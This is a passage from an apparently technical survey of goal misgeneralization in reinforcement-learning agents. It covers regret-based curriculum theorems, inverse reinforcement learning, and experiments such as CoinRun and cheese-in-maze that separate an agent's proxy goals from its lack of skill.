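Even a proxy in the middle column shows up only as a low score, which can have several causes. In the earlier example with the cheese in the side passage, a skilled corner-seeker fails 90% of the time, and a clumsy cheese-seeker might too. If so, a failure doesn't change the odds between those two explanations, although it does count against the agent being a skilled cheese-seeker.

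*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* provides a real example with its walkers. It scales their returns against a maximum of 300, and a fall subtracts 100. Ignoring minor penalties such as motor effort, a robot that covers a third of the course and then falls scores near 0, as does one that stands still. In the experiment with eight terrain features, agents trained with domain randomization averaged −5 on stumps and 11 on pits. Those averages are consistent with a robot that tries and falls, one that has learned to avoid the attempt because it is risky, or a mixture. Agents whose teacher minimized their return averaged −79 on pits, with very little variation between runs. A robot would score about that by taking a few steps and falling in, so lost or missing skill is the likelier explanation.

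An agent may also have the right goal and enough skill but too little time. A rough calculation can test this for the 51 × 51 mazes. Such a maze usually has 25 × 25 cells with exactly one route between any two, which makes 1,249 open squares. An agent that follows the wall all the way round crosses each link between neighbouring open squares twice, which takes 2,496 forward moves. Turning adds fewer than 1,900 steps, because the agent turns at most once on each visit to a cell, or twice at a dead end. The total is below 4,400 steps, and the limit was over 5,000. If the mazes follow that construction, an agent that kept strictly to the wall would always have reached the goal in time. ACCEL's 47% failure rate therefore probably came from agents that lost the wall or never followed it.

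*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* also reports results on mazes of 101 × 101 squares, where ACCEL's solve rate fell to 8%. Following the walls all the way around such a maze takes nearly 10,000 forward moves, plus turns. Even a perfect wall-follower would often fail under a limit of 5,000 steps, so interpreting the 8% requires knowing how many steps the agents were allowed.

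An agent can score low because a level has no solution. This is true of some of the test levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, so even an ideal agent would fall short of a perfect average. They use the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the practical ceiling.

### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers, from an agent's behaviour, a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. For example, a psychologist might watch a mouse to work out its motives. Observing behaviour in a single environment cannot identify a unique reward function, because infinitely many fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that can be resolved by observing the agent in more environments from the ambiguity that nobody can resolve.

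*Representational unidentifiability* remains because some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 changes no decision. This equivalence holds for tasks that never end, but in a maze that ends at the cheese, adding a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay reaching it. Amin and Singh also include constant reward functions in this category. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, so no observation can rule indifference out.

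*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. Corner and cheese are such a pair. For each environment $E$ and observed policy $\pi$, Amin and Singh define $K(E,\pi)$ as the set of reward functions under which $\pi$ is optimal. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state, the agent's own action is worth at least as much as any other action followed by a return to its usual policy. After $n$ environments, the candidates left are those in every set:

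$$K=K(E_1,\pi_1)\cap K(E_2,\pi_2)\cap\dots\cap K(E_n,\pi_n)$$

In the small maze, for example, let $c$ be the mouse's reward for cheese and $k$ its reward for the corner, with each attempt ending when the mouse reaches either one. If the cheese is at K and the mouse goes there, we can conclude only that $c+k\ge0$. This is consistent with both a pure cheese goal ($c=1$, $k=0$) and a pure corner goal ($c=0$, $k=1$). If the cheese is instead at D, which is exactly as far away as K, and the mouse goes to D, then $c\ge k$ and $c\ge0$, which rules out the pure corner goal. The pair $c=2$, $k=0$ is still possible, but it is the same cheese goal in different units.

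Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment, over a fixed set of states and actions, can remove all experimental unidentifiability with a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that the reward remains ambiguous even when a human and an agent work together, as long as they share only one environment. For tests of trained agents, this suggests that a handful of levels chosen to separate the candidate goals can be more informative than thousands of similar ones.

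The result doesn't fully apply here because it assumes the agent behaves optimally. Someone who applied the method to a mouse stuck in a dead end would conclude that the mouse finds dead ends rewarding. Testing in more environments can therefore help distinguish between possible goals, but this method can't distinguish a different goal from a lack of skill.

Langosco and colleagues connected this ambiguity to ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer knows the reward in that setting, so the ambiguity lies in the agent's training rather than in an observer's inference.

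### How far the existing suites can be defended

Supporters of the standard maze suite can reply that its design prevented the cheese problem from the start. Dennis and colleagues let the teacher change the goal's position as well as the walls. If the position is random, the goal lands on any particular square in fewer than 1% of training mazes. An agent that always headed for the same place would get almost no reward, except when it happened to pass the goal on the way. Nearly every training level is therefore distinguishing for location proxies, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues worry mainly about training in which such levels are very rare. On this view, training already teaches the right goal, so the tests only need to measure competence.

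This argument is good for fixed locations and directions. It is strongest for domain randomization and prioritized level replay, and weaker for PAIRED, whose teacher could favour some areas when it places the goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a cue until the goal could appear across quite a large region, so a little variation isn't enough. The measures of maze complexity that Jiang and colleagues track don't record where the goals were. A count of goal positions over a training run would settle whether they varied enough.

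Training penalises an agent for ignoring the goal much more than for being slow to leave the wall. ACCEL starts from empty rooms in which only 48 of the 169 squares lie along the wall, so an agent that followed walls and ignored the goal would miss about 70% of randomly placed goals. The agents that solved the large mazes almost certainly respond to a goal when they see one. But an agent that keeps to the wall for another ten steps with the goal already in view loses only 0.04 under the 2021 reward formula, so training does little to remove this habit. Tests in narrow corridors cannot reveal it.

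Randomising the goal's position doesn't reveal whether an agent is pursuing the goal's colour or its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The agent couldn't rely on location, but the training left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. In the standard mazes, the same ambiguity is harmless as long as the goal is the only green object. It matters when someone takes a high solve rate as a sign that the agent would pursue the right object elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to produce robust agents if the features left free to vary don't match the situations the agent will face. The teacher in the mazes can change the walls, the start and the goal's position, but it can't change the goal's colour or add a second green object, so seeking green will never reduce an agent's reward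 on any level the teacher builds.

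## What theory says a regret score can measure

A teacher can train a proxy goal out of an agent only if it has enough levels on which pursuing the proxy lowers the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how many are enough under two training objectives, the usual one of maximizing average return and minimax expected regret. Their theorems are about training, but the same arithmetic shows what an experimenter can conclude from a regret score.

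### Training levels and deployment levels

The model has one distribution of levels for training and another for deployment. In training, a share $\alpha$ of the levels are *C*-distinguishing, meaning that on each of them some proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best intended return. In deployment, the share is a larger value, $\beta$. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, and they worry most about the case where $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1. In the mouse example, the cheese might be in the corner on 99% of training levels but only 10% of deployment levels.

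For simplicity, the model leaves out levels where pursuing the proxy reduces the return by less than $C$ but more than zero, and it gives the policy full information about the level, as if the mouse had a complete map. The model allows for imperfect training, which can end with any policy whose score is within a slack $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

### How a corner-seeker can pass as nearly optimal

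Domain randomization maximizes the return averaged over a fixed training distribution. Theorem 1 applies to this objective when returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return.

The proof constructs such a policy. On each distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than $C$. On every other level it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal. All its losses therefore come from distinguishing levels, where it loses more than $C$ but at most 1:

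$$\text{loss in training}\le\alpha\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{loss in deployment}>\beta C$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.9$. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the slack of 0.02, so it counts as nearly optimal. In deployment it loses more than $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. If the best possible deployment return is 0.98, the mouse earns less than 0.17.

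Testing on fresh levels from the training distribution would barely help. A sample of 100 levels has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing no distinguishing level, and each distinguishing level it does contain lowers the average by at most 0.01.

Longer training or more distinguishing levels can rule out this mouse. It loses more than $\alpha C$ in training, so it no longer counts as nearly optimal once $\alpha C\ge\varepsilon$, which in the example means an $\alpha$ of at least about 0.022. But a mouse with a narrower fault could still count as nearly optimal. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the same slack, a mouse could ignore the cheese on a fifth of the distinguishing levels, such as those where the cheese is near the right-hand wall, and lose at most 0.02. If deployment mostly puts the cheese near that wall, this mouse does about as badly as the first.

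Theorem 1 shows only that such a policy is possible, and training might never find it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give some reason to think training would find it. They analysed an idealized form of Bayesian learning and predicted that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They then trained an agent in a small grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and later learned to go straight to the cheese.

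Corner-seeking was thus a stage on the way to the intended behaviour. Staying at that stage would have lost the agent much of the reward in that grid, because the cheese was usually elsewhere. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the agent would gain far less by learning the intended behaviour. This extrapolates from one small environment, but it suggests that training could plausibly produce the policy in Theorem 1.

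### What minimax regret rules out

Theorem 2 replaces the average over training levels with the worst case. A policy $\pi$ is approximately minimax-regret if

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected regret on a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, and the maximum covers every distribution over the level space. By Theorem 2, any such policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best intended return on the deployment distribution, whatever that distribution is.

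An agent that sees the whole level could in principle follow the best policy for each level and have zero regret everywhere. The first term on the right is therefore 0, and the policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The maximum covers the deployment distribution, so regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

This argument doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.9 on any distinguishing level where it takes the low-return route, and one such level is enough to rule it out, however rarely random sampling would produce one. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, a minimax-regret mouse loses at most 0.02 in deployment, while the mouse that Theorem 1 allows loses more than 0.81. The argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal either, so the guarantee also holds for proxies that nobody has thought of.

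If an imperfect teacher finds levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the worst, the agent's possible loss grows only to $\varepsilon+\delta$. In the example, a $\delta$ of 0.05 raises it to 0.07. But if the teacher never finds a distinguishing level, $\delta$ may be 0.9 or more, which leaves almost no guarantee.

Worst-case return is no substitute for regret. If the cheese is walled in on even one level, every policy, including the corner-seeker, has a worst-case return of 0, so all policies are equally good by that standard. Theorem 4 shows more generally that a policy can be optimal for worst-case return and still earn little more on other levels than the best policy earns on the worst ones. The size of the problem depends on how low the best achievable worst-case return is. If the cheese were reachable within 128 steps on every level and $\gamma=0.999$, that return would be about 0.88,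 and a corner-seeker that earned 0 on any level would not be optimal.

### Reading a regret score

By Theorem 2, an agent with low worst-case regret has both capability robustness and goal robustness. If its regret is at most 0.02 on every level, it must be able to reach the cheese and must actually do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution is approximately minimax-regret. An agent with high worst-case regret therefore can't be near-optimal under every possible shift.

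High regret is much less informative. Suppose two mice are tested on levels where the cheese is out of the corner 1% of the time. The first navigates perfectly but always goes to the corner. The second always seeks the cheese but gets stuck in an arrangement of walls that also occurs on 1% of levels. If we ignore discounting and lucky encounters with the cheese, both have an average regret of 0.01 and a worst-case regret of 1. Any other statistic computed from their regrets is also the same, so the experimenter again needs their paths, or at least the cheese's position on the failed levels, to tell them apart.

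Low *average* regret doesn't certify either property, since both of these mice have it. The worst-level test by Rutherford and colleagues is closer to what the theorem requires. In a sample of 10,000 levels, about 100 would have the cheese out of the corner, and the first mouse's success rate on its worst 1% of levels would be close to 0. But if only one level in 100,000 were distinguishing, a sample of that size would contain none about 90% of the time. A sample can show that bad levels are rare under the distribution it came from, whereas the certificate in Theorem 2 requires that there be none.

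Regret depends on the optimal policy, which *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes is generally unavailable, so experimenters usually have to estimate regret. If the estimate relies on the agent's own best return on a level, it captures less of the agent's regret the more consistently a mouse follows the proxy.

### Levels and rewards outside the guarantee

Theorem 2 applies only to levels the teacher can search. If the teacher can move walls but not the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret on all of those levels, so it satisfies the minimax criterion. The theorem does not cover a deployment level with the cheese elsewhere or, in the standard mazes, one with a second green object.

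The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. These levels are rare and unusual by assumption, so a designer is most likely to have overlooked something there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If a programming error rewarded the mouse for touching the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere, a regret-maximizing teacher would find those levels and train the mouse to go to the corner. The mouse's measured regret would be low because it would be calculated from the same faulty reward.

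### When the agent can't see the whole level

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that a single policy can be optimal on every level. An agent with a small field of view may have no such policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes where the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm and the agent can't see which. The agent gets a return of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. If it picks an arm at random with equal probability, its expected return is 0. The best policy for each maze alone gets 1, so the agent's regret is 1. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, because favouring one arm raises the regret on mazes where the goal is in the other. This unavoidable regret is called *irreducible regret*.

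A limited view causes irreducible regret when the states the agent can't rule out call for conflicting actions. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that the agent's uncertainty causes no regret if one action is best in essentially all of those states. The standard mazes have many such conflicts. Suppose the agent reaches a fork with the goal ten steps down one of two branches, out of sight. Choosing the wrong branch adds twenty steps, which lowers the return by 0.08 under the 2021 reward formula with a 250-step limit. Choosing at random therefore gives an expected regret of 0.04, whichever branch is right.

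Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to such agents, at a price. The agent's return is within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best that any policy with the same view could earn in deployment, where

$$g=\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_{\pi}G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})$$

is the *irreducible regret gap*. The first term is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can have, and the second is the lowest regret that any policy can have on the deployment levels.

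Beukman and colleagues' example shows how large the gap can be. Besides the T-mazes, their level space contains ordinary mazes that give a return of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, and a single policy can solve all of those. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze has a regret of 1 in the T-mazes and at most 0.9 in the ordinary ones. Its worst-case regret is 1, the lowest possible, so it counts as a minimax-regret agent. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, $g=1-0=1$, and the agent is guaranteed only a return within 1 of 0.9, which even an agent that always fails achieves. The guarantee therefore permits both an agent that can't navigate those mazes and one that navigates capably to the wrong place.

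High regret in a partially observed environment may therefore have a third explanation, that no agent could have done better. An experimenter who compares an agent's return with that of the shortest path will record regret even for an ideal searcher.

Mead and colleagues state the usual form of the UED guarantee, which is that the agent can solve every solvable level if agent and teacher reach equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions. Dennis and colleagues require that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level, and that the returns for success differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The returns for failure must also differ by less than that gap. The cheese task with 128 steps and $\gamma=0.999$ meets the condition on returns, since successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. The published maze rewards don't, because the fastest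 success earns almost 1 and the slowest only 0.1 or 0, depending on the formula. Minimax regret may still produce agents that solve all these mazes, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Refining the objective

In the T-maze example, a teacher that maximizes regret would keep choosing T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing more to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Their remedy, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, solves a series of games:

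1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the teacher chooses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimize the worst-case regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the teacher has chosen every level.

The first round covers the T-mazes and leaves their regret at 1. The second can reduce the regret on ordinary mazes to 0, provided the agent can tell them from T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the original worst-case bound and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. The agent may still do worse than it could on later levels, because the early rounds fix what it does in any situation it can't distinguish from one it met earlier. Running enough rounds to cover every level is also infeasible in practice. Abdel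 Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to restore the guarantee that the gap weakens.

### Wrong beliefs that look like wrong goals

An agent that can't see some feature of its level has to rely on how often that feature occurred in training, and a curriculum changes those frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. In one of their tasks, an agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent can't see which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana.

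In the real distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always choosing it earns $0.7\times3=2.1$ on average, while always choosing the banana earns $0.3\times10=3$, so the banana is better. If a curriculum made the apple correct on 90% of levels, the averages would be 2.7 for the apple and 1 for the banana, and the agent would learn to eat apples. It would then cross eight rooms skillfully and eat the wrong fruit. The agent would be pursuing the intended reward with a false belief about how often each fruit is correct, but to an observer this would look like goal misgeneralization.

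A teacher that maximizes regret is rewarded for distorting the frequencies. It can produce regret by choosing levels where the apple is correct if the agent always eats bananas, or levels where the banana is correct if the agent always eats apples. The minimax-regret policy balances the two by eating the apple with probability $x$ such that $3(1-x)=10x$, or $x=3/13$. Its regret is about 2.31 on every level. On the real distribution it earns about 2.79, which is 0.21 less than the banana policy. This is the gap in Theorem 3, because the lowest possible regret on the real distribution is $0.7\times3=2.1$, and $2.31-2.1=0.21$. Beukman and colleagues' refinement can't help because the agent can't tell the two kinds of level apart.

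In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, robust prioritized level replay kept switching the correct fruit and had the lowest returns of the methods tested. Domain randomization did better, levelling off at a return of around 1. Agents did best when the apple was kept correct 70% of the time and the curriculum varied only the rooms, and these agents settled on the banana.

This simple fix prevents the curriculum from giving the agent extra practice with rare hazards. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the curriculum choose the levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. They tested it on Formula One tracks with invisible patches of ice. At each step, a second simulator starts from the car's current state and redraws the ice according to its real frequency and the car's experience so far. The agent learns from the outcome in this second simulator.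 The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state and knowledge of the real frequencies.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust prioritized level replay | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (about 6% of segments on average) | 581 | 543 | 616 |
| 40% of segments | 95 | 43 | 195 |
| 60% of segments | −76 | −115 | −1 |

These are mean returns over ten training runs. Robust replay gave the car less ice than domain randomization did, probably because clear tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret. A car that has learned to expect clear roads could drive onto ice too fast. This might look like a preference for speed over staying on the track or like poor control, and the returns in the table are consistent with both.

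Such errors occur only when the agent's observations leave the hidden feature uncertain, so a mouse that can see its whole maze doesn't make them. In the standard mazes, the agent can make them until it sees the goal. If a teacher usually put the goal at the end of a corridor, an agent might learn to search corridor ends first, and so behave much as if its goal were to reach them. If the goal then appeared halfway down a corridor, an agent that was only searching would turn towards it, while one that wanted to reach the corridor's end would keep going.

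## Experiments that move the reward away from its usual cue

Moving the goal halfway down a corridor would be a small version of the tests that Langosco and colleagues ran in 2022. In most of their tasks, the reward came with a cue throughout training, such as a place or a colour. They then separated the two and watched which one the agent followed. The agents received only the pixels of the game image and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which were generated randomly rather than chosen by a teacher. The games were adapted from Procgen, a suite built for testing generalization. The test designs also suit curriculum-trained agents, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt similar tasks for them.

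### Four tasks with an unreliable cue

| Task | What pays | Training levels | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Coin at a random reachable place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze I | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the corner |
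| Maze II | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line at a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. The agent still crossed the test levels competently, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why it left the coin behind.

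Keys and Chests is different because no cue coincides perfectly with the reward. Keys are scarce in training, so an agent that collects every key does well. In the test only half the keys are useful, and collecting the rest delays the reward. The agent collected them anyway, and sometimes it also spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to seek keys because they come across keys more often than they earn rewards. They describe the behaviour as routine but give no rate.

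They also don't compare this agent with one trained on levels with plenty of keys, which would show how much key-collecting to expect from an agent that had learned the task properly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of comparison in a similar task. The agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but each can destroy a monster. Agents trained on 25-step attempts, in which monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after most of the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step attempts. Agents trained on 100-step attempts behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, so the short training attempts caused the extra shield-collecting.

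### Touching the coin by accident

A CoinRun agent that ignores coins still touches many of them, because it crosses the whole level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the original way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin on 59.13% of them, which is weak evidence of even partial success, because a scripted agent that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it on 55.50%.

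With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. Skill can. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably got further and ran into more coins. (The paper promotes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, but these two figures don't depend on it.)

The *invisible-coin baseline* used by Langosco and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how often the agent would touch a coin it can't see. The agent's skill is the same whether or not the coin is visible, so a difference in how often it touches the coin should come from its response to seeing it. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests they weren't completely indifferent to coins.

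Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. These agents therefore seem to have collected coins on shifted levels by accident.

A success is weaker evidence that an agent seeks the reward when agents often reach it by accident. If a skilled coin-seeker gets the coin 95% of the time and an agent that ignores coins gets it 55% of the time, one success multiplies the odds of coin-seeking by only 1.7, compared with 9.5 for the cheese in the side passage, where accidents were rarer. One failure still divides the odds by 9.

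### Moving right or going to the wall

Langosco and colleagues made the tall wall at the end of CoinRun levels permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or moving right. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the part of its network that predicts reward gave the highest values just before the wall.

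This is strong evidence that the agent was not trying to reach the wall. It is weaker evidence that the agent has a goal of reaching the right-hand side, because training levels ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn when to stop. A habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would produce the same result.

### How few exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random on some training levels. Changing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and changing more reduced it further.

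Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is consistent with a worse outcome than the one observed. If an agent that ignores coins still touches about half of the misplaced ones, then with 2% random placement it loses only about 1% of its training reward. Imperfect training could leave a fault that small uncorrected, but here training mostly corrected it. One possible reason is that going to the coin also earns the reward on the other 98% of levels, so an agent loses no reward by learning to do it.

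In their replication, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents trained with coins placed uniformly within the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The coin had three possible positions, spaced 10% of the level apart, so if these were equally likely, it was short of the end in two-thirds of training levels. It was therefore enough to place the coin anywhere in a few training levels, or slightly short of the end in many.

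Unlike in CoinRun, agents in the maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. This may be because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the end gets nothing, while a mouse that goes to the corner first and then looks around still gets the cheese a few steps later.

### Two failure rates from different levels

The CoinRun series reports a capability-failure rate and a goal-failure rate, but they come from different levels. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. They counted goal failures, in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, on levels with random coins. This means that the goal-failure rate can fall for the wrong reason, as with these two imaginary agents that both ignore coins:

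| Outcome on levels with random coins | Agent that never dies | Agent that dies on 20% of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the coin | 55% | 44% |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 45% | 36% |
| Dies or gets stuck first | 0% | 20% |
| Misses, as a share of the levels where it reached the coin or the end | 45% | 45% |

The second agent's goal-failure rate is 9 points lower, even though it has the same goal and is only less skilled. The capability rate would reflect this lower skill only if the agent also died on training levels. It might survive those, because an agent that has learned to chase coins takes detours on shifted levels that it never needs when the coin is at the end. Armstrong and colleagues show one level with a randomly placed coin where their standard agent stayed stuck on the left, near some monsters, and reached neither the coin nor the end.

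It is unclear how much this affected the published series. An experimenter can avoid the problem by counting all three outcomes on the same shifted levels and calculating the share in the last row.

Even that share assumes that an agent able to reach the end could also have reached the coin. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the *intended* goal in the test setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. If a coin lies on a platform that the agent has never learned to climb, missing it is a capability failure, even if the agent then runs to the end.

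### Colour, shape and what the agent can see

The 89% figure for Maze II leaves out trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. With 102 trials, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 82% to 94%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that objects can disappear when the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference, which heads for the only object it can see and chooses at random if it sees both or neither, would reach the gem first about 65% of the time (50% plus half of the 30-point difference in visibility). The observed 89% still suggests a preference, though a weaker one than it first seems.

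They then built a cleaner version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 levels. For each agent they recorded how often it reached a given object first and how many steps it took on average. Trained agents took about 4 steps, while a randomly moving agent took about 96. The CoinRun series did not make both measurements on the same levels.

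An agent going to a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference.

Most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but many chose the line when it was green. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the agent receives separate numbers for red, green and blue. Some agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line by its red component and others by its green one. Their apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a preference for one colour channel, and changing the random seed alone could change that preference.

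This explanation is incomplete. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in a single channel, and tested them with a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

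### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 276 pairs of test objects because a single pair can give misleading results. Their agents saw the whole of an 8 × 8 maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goal had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, while others trained on two goals in sequence, for 3 million steps each. Of the 298 agents, 108 saw only goal objects in training. The rest had an unrewarded second object in the maze for at least part of their training.

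In the test, each maze contained two objects, drawn from 24 combinations that included one new colour and two new shapes. Each agent made 100 attempts with every pair, and Brown and Young recorded whether it reached the first object, the second or neither within 200 steps.

They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to summarize. They gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B is

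$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 200 points means that the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is a substantial result.

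Earlier goals also affected the scores. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

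Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. An object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and training raises these until the goal object's value reaches a fixed target. If every feature learns equally fast, all values start at 0 and the target is 1, each stage of training changes the values of the goal's two features by

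$$v_{\text{feature}}\;\leftarrow\;v_{\text{feature}}+\tfrac12\,(1-v_{\text{goal}})$$

Training on a red cross alone gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to crosses. Training on a red diamond first gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamonds, so the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. Only 0.5 remains to be shared out:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
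| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In this simplified version, the second agent values a red diamond at 1.25 and its current goal, the red cross, at 1. The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, which mainly set how fast the agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others.

### How well training history predicts the later goal

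Brown and Young measured the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies of the three outcomes with a loss that is 0 for a perfect prediction. The losses below are for agents left out of the fitting. The percentages show how often each model correctly predicted an agent's favourite object, again excluding near-ties, but they are for the agents used to fit the model. The last column excludes attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

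| Information used | Loss | Favourite correct, all attempts | Favourite correct, ignoring "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.153 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| None (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 | – | – |

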